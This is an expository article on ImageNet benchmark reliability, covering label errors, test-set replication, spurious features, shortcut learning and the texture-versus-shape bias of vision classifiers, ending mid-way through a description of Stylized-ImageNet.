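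In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues at Google examined the mistakes of a vision transformer with 3 billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. On a subset of the validation images for which experts had already listed several valid labels, the model scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all. They confirmed one answer, "taxi", by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up what its taxis look like. The panel ruled that 298 of the 676 were correct answers, unclear cases or faulty labels. The other 378 were real mistakes, which put the model's accuracy at 97.9%.

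| Kind of mistake | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% |
| Naming a similar class when the real object has no class in ImageNet | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% |

The panel called about 40% of the mistakes "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one mistake under "spurious correlation", the model answered "desktop computer" for an image of a desk with a monitor and a mouse, although no computer was visible.

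The 13.8% comes to only about 50 photographs, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on surroundings, because the panel looked only at mistakes. If the model recognises an ox by the meadow around it, the answer counts as correct, so the panel did not review it.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators and gave them related classes in groups. The annotators first studied the photographs in each class and rewrote its definition where necessary. They then drew boxes around the objects in all 50,000 validation images, using suggestions from several models. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet-1k object. A third of the images show more than one class.

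By the same team's count, only 14.9% of images have several labels in ReaL. Much of the difference depends on what counts as being in the picture. The annotators first tried to label everything they could find, but the results depended on how far each person zoomed in, so the team changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. The 12% is also uncertain because the annotators were not wildlife experts and may sometimes have overruled a correct original label.

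Label errors are especially common in test sets that researchers build from difficult images. If 600 of 10,000 photographs are mislabelled, and a model's prediction differs from the label on 90% of those and 6% of the rest, its apparent failures will include 540 mislabelled images and 564 correctly labelled ones. Almost half of the apparent failures would be label errors, compared with 6% of the original photographs. Something similar happened with ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that were difficult for models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 5,646 of them to the ImageNet validation set. For 39% of these, the ReaL raters had accepted none of the suggested labels, compared with 6% for the validation set as a whole.

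### Rebuilding the test set

Better labels don't show whether a model would score as well on other photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original procedure with new pictures from Flickr and new workers. On the main version of their 10,000-image test set, ImageNetV2, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than on the original test images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a model that was better on the old images was better on the new ones by at least as much.

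Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that models' accuracy suffers with even a small increase in difficulty. Years of tuning models on the same 50,000 validation images does not seem to have inflated the scores, because the newest models, which had gone through the most rounds of selection, did not lose the most accuracy on the new images.

The difficulty of the images depends on how many workers must agree before an image is included. Models scored slightly higher on the strictest of ImageNetV2's three versions than on the original ImageNet. The team knew that the level of agreement mattered, so they tried to match ImageNet's level in the main version. They showed old and new images to about ten workers each and chose new images with similar shares of yes votes.

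*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* found a flaw in that matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would accept an image. Say there are two kinds of picture, clear ones that 90% of people would accept and doubtful ones that 50% would accept. A clear picture gets exactly eight yes votes out of ten 19.4% of the time, and a doubtful one 4.4% of the time. Now take two pools of pictures:

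| | Clear pictures in the pool | Clear pictures among those with 8 of 10 votes | Their true acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already filtered, like ImageNet | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Fresh from a search | 30% | 65% | 76% |

Pictures from the two pools have equally good votes, but more of those from the second pool are doubtful ones that received good votes by chance. (The percentages in this example are invented.) The same thing happened with the Flickr photographs, so the pictures in the new test set were less clear-cut than its makers had intended. After correcting for this, the later study estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

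This account and the first one fit together. The new images were harder, and the statistical bias is a large part of the reason.

Label problems may explain some of what is left, though the evidence is weaker. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found more than one valid label for about 48% of the images in ImageNetV2 and only 16% in the original, but the two figures come from different relabelling projects. An earlier study that the paper cites used a single method on 1,000 images and found similar rates, 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for the original.

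Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong. They took images on which two quite different models agreed and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label. To estimate how many of these contradictions were label errors, they assumed that the models make real mistakes as often on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set. If the ImageNetV2 images are harder, the estimate is too high.

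### Rankings on a different dataset

ImageNetV2 kept ImageNet's classes and much of its procedure. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed both in *ImageNot*, a dataset about as large as ImageNet-1k but with different classes. They selected its images from the web by caption, without having workers check them. They then trained well-known model designs from the history of ImageNet on the new dataset from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by about as much as it had there.

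This is good evidence that ImageNet scores can rank ways of building and training a classifier. But a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, since accuracy levels change a lot from one dataset to another. The evidence also doesn't show that the better designs rely more on the object itself, because objects appear in their usual surroundings in both datasets.

### Scores in 2026

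Top scores on ImageNet have moved little in recent years. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, the largest models had already passed 90% top-1 accuracy in 2022. Volkov and colleagues compared classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, a relative of CLIP called SigLIP 2, and general multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. EVA-02, a vision transformer, scored highest, with 91.3% on the original labels.

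| Model | Original labels | New labels | One object, old label confirmed | One object, old label rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 45.9% |

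These figures exclude the 1,886 images without a valid class, and either name counts as correct where two classes mean the same thing, so they are not plain top-1 scores.

If the new labels are right, a model that identified every object correctly, and always guessed which of several objects ImageNet had named, would score about 88% on the old labels, because those are valid for only 43,964 of the 50,000 images. Real models have scored above 90%, which is possible only by matching some labels that the annotators rejected.

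The results for EVA-02 show the same thing. Its valid answers on images where the old label holds could not account for its 91.3% score, even if they had all matched that label. The published numbers imply that it also gave the rejected label for at least a third of the 4,150 remaining images. Some of these will be ordinary mistakes, because a wrong label often names something that looks similar, and in some cases the annotators may have been wrong. But the general models, which depend less on ImageNet's labels, score lowest on the images where the old label holds and highest on the rest.

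A lead of one point corresponds to 500 of the 50,000 photographs, and the new annotators rejected the labels of about 6,000. Among the best models, such a lead could come entirely from those 6,000, so it is weak evidence of which model recognises objects better. The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 is too large for label errors to explain, because it is still 16 points on photographs with a single object and an undisputed label.

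Part of that gap may come from how the general models are tested. A classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes, whereas a multimodal model writes text that must then be matched to a class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on 625 classes. LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0% on the original labels when it could describe the object freely and software picked the class with the closest meaning. It scored only 43.4% when it had to copy a name from the full list, because any answer outside the list counted as wrong. Multiple-choice questions with four options produced much higher scores, but these fell by 10 to 15 points when the wrong options were classes easily confused with the right one.

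### ImageNet as a test of image generators

Researchers also use ImageNet to compare models that generate images. Each model generates pictures from class names, usually 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. The standard score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Researchers calculate it by running real and generated images through Inception, an older classifier, and comparing the average and spread of the two sets of feature vectors. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same average and spread. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) points out that FID is closely tied to ImageNet's classes and is a poor measure of quality for other kinds of picture, because Inception was trained to recognise objects.

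A good FID on ImageNet is also only a rough guide to how well a method will generate images from written descriptions, which is what most people use image generators for. In *DiffusionBench*, a preprint from the Australian National University and the design company Canva, Leng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained 21 versions of an image generator on ImageNet and again on captioned images, with almost the same settings. The correlations between FID and three measures of text-to-image quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.58 (negative because a lower FID is better), so FID accounts for only 14% to 34% of the variation in those measures. One version had an FID of 1.86, among the better results, but came last of the 21 on a test of whether images contain the objects described in the text. Broad families of methods did rank the same way on both tasks, so FID is still useful for separating weak approaches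 from strong ones. It is least informative between 1 and 2, where most of the leading methods now score. The experiment used fairly small models and short training runs, and the three text-to-image measures did not always agree, so the correlation could be different for larger systems.

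## What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is one that is correlated with a class in the data but does not imply it, and that a model has learned to treat as evidence for the class. Hummingbird feeders are an example. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) reports that about 15% of ImageNet-1k's training photographs of hummingbirds contain a feeder, and another 15% contain part of one. Several classifiers trained on ImageNet labeled pictures of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". The researchers acknowledge that "spurious" is hard to define properly, and they base their definition on two sets of images.

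### From correlated to harmful

Let Cₖ be the set of images that contain an object of class k, here a hummingbird, and S the set of images that contain a feature s, here a feeder. The feeder is a correlated feature of the class if some images show both (Cₖ ∩ S is not empty) and some show a feeder without a hummingbird (S ∖ Cₖ is not empty). Clouds also meet these two conditions for hummingbirds, so the definition further requires that the feature occur frequently with the object, but without a specific threshold.

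A correlated feature becomes spurious when a classifier learns it as a feature of the class. It becomes harmful when it is enough by itself to make the classifier predict the class in an image that doesn't contain the object. Of the three labels, only "correlated" depends on the photographs alone. The other two also depend on the model, so the same feeder could be harmful in one classifier and merely correlated in another trained on the same images.

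Harmful features cause two types of error. In a spurious class extension, the classifier answers "hummingbird" on all of Cₖ ∪ S rather than only on Cₖ, so it also gives that label to feeders without hummingbirds. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because ImageNet-1k has no class for feeders and so no test images of feeders alone. A spurious shared feature appears in two classes, but more often in one. Jets of water, for example, appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". These errors lower test accuracy, because "fountain" is a class with its own test images.

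Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a whole decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails on images that differ systematically from them, where the intended rule would still work. This separates shortcuts from rules that fail even on the training images, and from overfitted rules, which fit the training images but fail on new ones from the same source.

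The two definitions don't always pick out the same cases. Here are three rules for answering "hummingbird", with the result each gives on three kinds of picture:

| Answer "hummingbird" if the picture shows | Bird and feeder | Bird only | Feeder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bird of the right kind | right | right | right |
| a feeder | right | wrong | wrong |
| either one | right | right | wrong |

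A model that relies on the feeder alone misses most hummingbirds, so it fails an ordinary test and its rule is not a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. A model that predicts "hummingbird" when it detects either the bird or a feeder does well on ImageNet but fails on empty feeders. Its rule is therefore a shortcut, even though the model recognises the bird well. Neuhaus and colleagues use "shortcut learning" more narrowly, for the worst case, in which the model has learned the spurious feature but not the object.

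### Wrong labels, useful context and non-robust features

Spurious features don't depend on labelling errors. A picture of an empty feeder labelled "hummingbird" has the wrong label, but if someone corrected every label in ImageNet, a feeder would still be a good predictor of the label "hummingbird".

Relying on context is a fault only when the model gives it too much weight. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, but they make far fewer mistakes than models do when those surroundings are missing. Suppose a bird adds 6 to the logit for "hummingbird", a feeder adds 2, and the best rival class has a logit of 4 (all invented numbers). The feeder then makes the model more confident when a bird is present, but a feeder alone doesn't lead it to predict "hummingbird". If the feeder added 5, the model would predict "hummingbird" even without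 a bird.

The standard ImageNet-1k classifier has no "none of these" class, so even a weak cue can determine its prediction if the picture contains no stronger one. Predicting "hummingbird" for an empty feeder is therefore only modest evidence of harm unless the model's confidence is also high. Pictures of bees on a feeder are better evidence, because classifiers labeled these "hummingbird" too, although the correct label, "bee", was available.

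Non-robust features are a different idea, which comes from research on adversarial examples: images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

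E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E stands for the average over all images. In other words, f tends to be high for one class and low for the other. The feature is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that does not meet this condition is non-robust. To show that such features exist, the team made tiny changes to training images so that a standard model assigned each one to a different class, and then relabelled the images with that class. A person would see a picture of a dog with the wrong label. The team trained new models on these images and tested them on unaltered ones. On Restricted ImageNet, a version with a few broad classes, normal training gave 96.6% accuracy. Training on the altered images gave 87.9% when the new classes were random. When the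 team gave every image in a class the same new label, so that the features a person can see predicted the wrong class, accuracy was still 64.4%.

Non-robust features therefore help on ordinary test images, as spurious features do, but a feature can be one without being the other. A feeder is spurious, but no invisible change to the pixels removes it from the picture. A faint pattern in a dog's fur might be non-robust, but it isn't spurious because it is part of the dog.

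Researchers dispute how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, models should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and don't directly use features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases, so this finding is compatible with their main one, that some invisible patterns predict labels.

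### Koalas, flags, pucks and coats

The definitions are easy to apply to feeders, but other features test them harder.

Koalas live in eucalyptus trees and eat the leaves, so a model that associates the leaves with koalas has learned a real correlation, not an artifact of how the photos were taken. The leaves are still a harmful spurious feature, because classifiers label images of plants with no animal in them as "koala", and in one case an image of a grasshopper among leaves. Although a wild koala suggests a eucalyptus, the leaves are weak evidence of a koala because most eucalyptus trees contain none.

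The American flag is the spurious feature for the class "flagpole". ImageNet-1k has a class for the pole but none for the flag, so "flagpole" is arguably the best available answer for a close-up of a flag. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for both, so the same answer would be an ordinary mistake there. Neuhaus and colleagues expected that features with their own class in ImageNet-21k, including feeders and eucalyptus, would stop being spurious for models trained on that dataset. Those models did better but still had trouble with flagpoles.

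The hockey puck class raises a problem with Cₖ, because the puck is often tiny or invisible and the standard cropping of test images can remove it. Players and the edge of the rink fill the picture instead, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that models have never learned to recognise the puck. An image without a puck lies outside Cₖ, so its label is wrong. But a model can match that label only by using the spurious feature, so behaviour that is harmful under the definition is scored as correct.

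A dog's coat raises the opposite problem. Spotted cushions exist, so by the set conditions alone a Dalmatian's spots are a correlated feature, like the feeder. Few people would call them spurious, because they are part of the dog. The definition gives the expected result only if someone has already decided which properties belong to the object and which merely accompany it. This is why texture in general is disputed. Geirhos and colleagues count texture as a real attribute of an object, but think it is a mistake to define the object by texture alone, which leads to a cat with an elephant's skin being classified as an elephant.

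### Image, dataset or purpose

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, so their correlation is spurious. Someone could still predict the tides quite well from the brightness of the night, so a non-causal cue is not necessarily a bad one.

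In a first sample of 65 machine learning papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Across the literature they surveyed, they identified four practical reasons researchers instead gave for objecting to a correlation: the cue is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it could cause social or ethical harm.

These reasons can conflict. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine one may want a model to do better than people, in which case a cue that no doctor uses could be welcome. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the class. Taken literally, that would mean the feeder is not spurious, because it predicts its label very well within ImageNet. The definition makes sense only if it means non-predictive in some other setting, which someone has to choose.

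So whether a feature such as a feeder is spurious depends on more than its presence in the image. It also depends on how often feeders appear with hummingbirds in the dataset, whether that affects the model's answer, and what the model is used for. Someone sorting sports photographs may be happy to find every hockey game under "puck", but a biologist counting koalas from automatic cameras can't accept empty trees labelled as koalas. Harmfulness as Neuhaus and colleagues define it depends less on purpose than most of these notions, because one can test it by showing a model the feature without the object. But the definition still assumes that the user wants the class name to mean the object.

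### Why training on ImageNet invites shortcuts

The case for expecting shortcuts in ImageNet models rests on three premises:

1. The cue predicts the label in both the training images and the test images.
2. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, whether or not it is part of the object.
3. The cue is easier to learn than the object.

If all of them hold, a model should come to rely on the cue, and an ordinary test should fail to show it.

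Neuhaus and colleagues report that 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images show a feeder, which would be 195 images in a class of 1,300. They found no hummingbird feeders in the other training classes, but suppose that 5 images there did show one. Then 195 of the 200 images with a feeder, or 97.5%, would be labelled "hummingbird", compared with about 0.1% of all images in the dataset. The validation images came from the same kind of search, so probably seven or eight of the class's 50 show a feeder too.

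Of the 1,300 hummingbird images, 1,105 have no feeder, so a model can't recognize the class from feeders alone. This limits how much the cue can help, but training still favors using it because a feeder, when present, is excellent evidence of a hummingbird. Collecting more images in the same way wouldn't change this, since doubling every count leaves the 97.5% unchanged.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, so ears or a tail are no more natural to it than any other equally predictive feature. One reply is that the object also predicts the label, usually better than the cue does. A model that recognised every hummingbird could not reduce its errors by also using the feeder.

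That reply assumes that the model learns the bird first. In the final layer, each photograph changes the weights of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that class. If a feeder has raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the photograph changes those weights by only a ninth as much, so the model learns less about the bird from it. The model can still learn the bird from the 1,105 photographs without a feeder, which fits with models learning both cues. Where the surroundings appear in nearly every picture, as with pucks, the model has few photographs left from which to learn the object. The order in which a model learns its cues therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on which cues are easier to learn.

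### Is the cue easier to learn?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. For example, a single straight cut by colour separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. Shape could separate swans from bears almost perfectly, but it needs a more complicated boundary.

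Researchers tested which kind of feature networks rely on by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph in each image. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. When they shuffled the digits among the test images, the trained networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the photographs instead barely changed the networks' accuracy, because they had learned to use only the digits.

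In other tests, on artificial data, networks relied on a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and ignored more complicated ones that could give 100%. This is strong evidence that networks can favor a simple feature over a more reliable one, but the data were designed to separate simplicity cleanly from reliability. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely.

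Some researchers also credit simplicity bias with making networks generalise well, since Occam's razor suggests that a simple rule is less likely to be a memorised accident. The bias need not favour the background, because in some classes the object may be the simplest thing to learn. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) warns that the bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group of images is more complex for the model than another.

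Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. A cue correlated with the object can be useful context, so even the statistically best classifier may use it to some extent. They therefore measure how much a network relies on the cue and subtract how much the best classifier does.

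In artificial data where the object's feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, networks relied more on a cue that was equally predictive but more available. If the cue was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Linear models had almost no such bias. Adding a single layer with a non-linear function produced the bias, and more layers made it larger.

Their theory describes the trade-off for an idealised two-layer network. Let a be a feature's strength in the input, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a · μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is more than about 1.24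 times as strong as the other. The proof uses several approximations, so this number illustrates the trade-off and shouldn't be applied to a real ImageNet model.

Size can make a feature more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that helped to predict the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable of the two. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than objects do, so their size could explain part of their influence. The team also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The more reliable the background was in training, the worse the network did on birds in the wrong setting, and the drop was much larger than for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped. Models pretrained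 on ImageNet behaved similarly, so this study is the most relevant evidence here on whether some cues are easier to learn than others.

Two papers from 2026 complicate the picture by varying how reliable an easy cue is. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept several image models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their feature vectors. They then tested it on images with the object of one class and the texture of another:

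| Texture matched the class in training | Answers matching the object | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The models and the textures were the same in every row, so the difference came only from how reliable the textures were. The team also trained whole networks, first on images with unreliable textures. These networks matched the object 30.5% of the time. After one pass through images with perfectly reliable textures, that fell to 4.7%, so the earlier training gave almost no lasting protection against relying on texture.

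Truong and Truong (2026) used a coloured border around CIFAR-10 photographs as the cue in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. Networks scored 78.2% on photographs without borders when the colour had matched the class in half the training images, 58.5% when it had matched in 95% of them, and 10.2%, about chance, when it had matched in all of them. Mismatched borders on one training image in twenty were therefore enough for the networks to learn a good deal about the objects.

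The same paper proposes that networks learn the easy cue first and may drop it later under weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. The evidence for this is weak. The predicted timing was wrong on CIFAR-10, the change did not appear on Waterbirds, and networks with the least weight decay did best on photographs without borders. The paper also contradicts itself about whether shortcuts need larger or smaller weights.

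The border results suggest why feeders and rinks have such different effects. Hummingbirds without feeders are common in ImageNet, so training favors learning the bird itself, and a model may use the feeder as extra evidence. Pucks without rinks are much rarer, so a model can do well on that class without learning what a puck looks like.

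## The experiment that set texture against shape

Researchers used to assume that a CNN recognises an object by piecing together its shape. A review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describes a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects small arrangements of edges, a third that may combine these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that detect objects as combinations of parts. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) supported this view with evidence that networks trained on ordinary photographs respond to very small differences in shape and can account for human shape judgements.

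In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People nearly always answered with the shape, while the networks mostly answered with the texture. Later writers often cite the study for three claims at once: that texture is enough to classify ImageNet's photographs, that networks trained on them prefer texture when it conflicts with shape, and that training a network to use shape makes it more robust. These claims need different evidence, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

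### How far local evidence goes

In this research, a texture is a pattern with the same statistics throughout a region, such as fur or gravel. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to describe textures using a trained network's own filters. Write Fᵢₖ for the response of filter i at position k in the image. For each pair of filters i and j in a layer, they calculated

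Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Suppose that at three positions one filter's responses are 2, 0 and 1, and another's are 1, 3 and 0. Then G for the pair is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 2. Reordering the positions doesn't change the sum, so G measures how strongly two features occur together but not where they occur.

The team calculated these numbers from the last pooling layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the full network, so discarding the positions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, each position in such a late layer already summarises a sizeable region of the image, so the numbers can still reflect fairly large parts of an object.

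Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, put a strict limit on the size of those pieces. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the 3 × 3 filters are replaced by filters that cover a single position. Each feature vector then depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, even the largest patch covers about 2% of the area. A BagNet scores every patch separately and averages the results:

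zₖ = (1/P) Σₚ (wₖ · hₚ + bₖ)

Here hₚ is the feature vector of patch p, P is the number of patches, and the other terms make up the usual final layer. The formula does not depend on where each patch is. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

Geirhos and colleagues report top-5 accuracies for BagNets of 70.0% with 9-pixel patches, 80.3% with 17-pixel patches and 86.4% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the two larger patch sizes are slightly higher, at 80.5% and 87.6%. The 17-pixel version is about as accurate as AlexNet.

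Some of the most useful patches contained neither texture nor any part of the object. For "tench", a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Others contained a small piece of shape, such as a flamingo's beak. The BagNet results therefore show that local evidence of many kinds, not only texture, is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs.

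The BagNet results do not show that ordinary networks use only local evidence. A BagNet cannot relate distant parts of an image, but ResNet-50 can, and it is 6.5 points more accurate than the best BagNet. To see how much ordinary networks relate distant parts, Brendel and Bethge covered separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the loss of evidence from covering all the patches equals the sum of the separate losses. VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, behaved almost the same way when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this pattern, so they combine distant parts more.

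### Jagged hammers and glass animals

Psychologists tested ordinary networks by altering the shapes themselves. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. They made one version with the parts rearranged and another that kept the overall shape but had a jagged edge like a saw's.

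| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% correct |
| Jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% correct |

VGG-19 apparently used short stretches of outline, such as the claw of the hammer, but made little use of how they fit together. Six pictures are a very small sample, but the contrast with people is hard to attribute to chance.

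The same team found that VGG-19's top five answers included the correct one for only 2 of 20 glass figurines, 2 of 40 outline drawings and 20 of 40 black silhouettes. These failures are weaker evidence about shape because the pictures look very different from the network's training photographs. When the researchers showed it the same silhouettes in white on black, it recognised only 7, although the shapes had not changed.

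A more direct test used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot covered in the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class for 23 of the 40 pictures. It favoured texture for 17 of the 20 animal shapes but shape for 14 of the 20 man-made objects. For most of the pictures, though, neither class was among its top five answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about which cue the network prefers when it can recognise both.

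### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues wanted images that looked more natural and contained two recognisable cues. They made them with the method in Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. The method takes one picture for its content, such as a cat, and another for its style, such as a close-up of elephant skin. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to reduce

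L = α L(content) + β L(style)

The content loss compares a network's responses to the new image with its responses to the cat, position by position. The style loss compares the values of G, which contain no information about position, for the new image and the elephant skin. Backpropagation here works out how to adjust each pixel instead of each weight. The constants α and β set the balance between the two losses. Usually no image can bring both losses to zero, because content and style are never completely separable.

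The resulting cue-conflict image has a cat's outline, eyes and ears but is covered in grey wrinkles. ResNet-50 classified the original photograph as "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%, and the combined image as "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

The researchers used 16 everyday categories, such as "bear" and "truck". They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Animals have obvious textures, but for man-made objects such as bottles, the researchers used pictures of many of the objects side by side. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280 (16 × 16 × 5). The two categories matched in 80 of these, so the analysis of conflicts used the other 1,200.

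Ten people classified all of the images in a dark room. Each trial showed a small square to look at for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 and a pattern of noise for another 200. (The main text of the paper gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but only 200 fits the stated length of a trial.) The noise was meant to interrupt further processing in the brain, for a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked which object they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer. The full study had nine experiments, with 97 people and 48,560 trials.

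The networks saw the same images, and the team converted their answers to the 16 categories using WordNet, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. If a network gave 240 shape answers, 560 texture answers and 400 others, its shape bias would be 240/800, or 30%, although only 20% of all its answers matched the shape. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

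| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

AlexNet, the least accurate of these networks on ImageNet, had the results closest to people's. Three other designs gave results similar to ResNet-50's. A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, did too, which suggests that the preference is not specific to ImageNet.

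In another experiment, the researchers told ten new participants to ignore shape and answer by texture. These participants still showed a substantial shape bias, so the difference between people and networks did not come from how people interpreted the neutral instructions.

The networks' texture bias was less pronounced when the team filled silhouettes with textures, much as Baker and colleagues had done. The figures in the table therefore apply to images made by style transfer, and other ways of setting texture against shape can produce different figures.

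The score also shows which cue wins, but not by how much. Suppose elephant skin always added 4 to the logit for "elephant" and a cat's outline always added 3 to the logit for "cat". The network would label every image of a cat with elephant skin "elephant" and have a shape bias of 0%, even though shape carried almost as much weight as texture. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, where both cues point to "cat", it would use both. The experiment is good evidence that these networks prefer texture in this kind of conflict, but not that they ignore shape in normal use. Later papers, such as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), address the dispute over the result and the method.

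### Training on repainted photographs

If networks rely on texture because it predicts the labels, training them on a dataset where texture doesn't predict the labels should push them towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues built such a dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every photograph in ImageNet-1k in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur, for example, keeps its outline but may have the brushstrokes of a landscape painting instead of fur.

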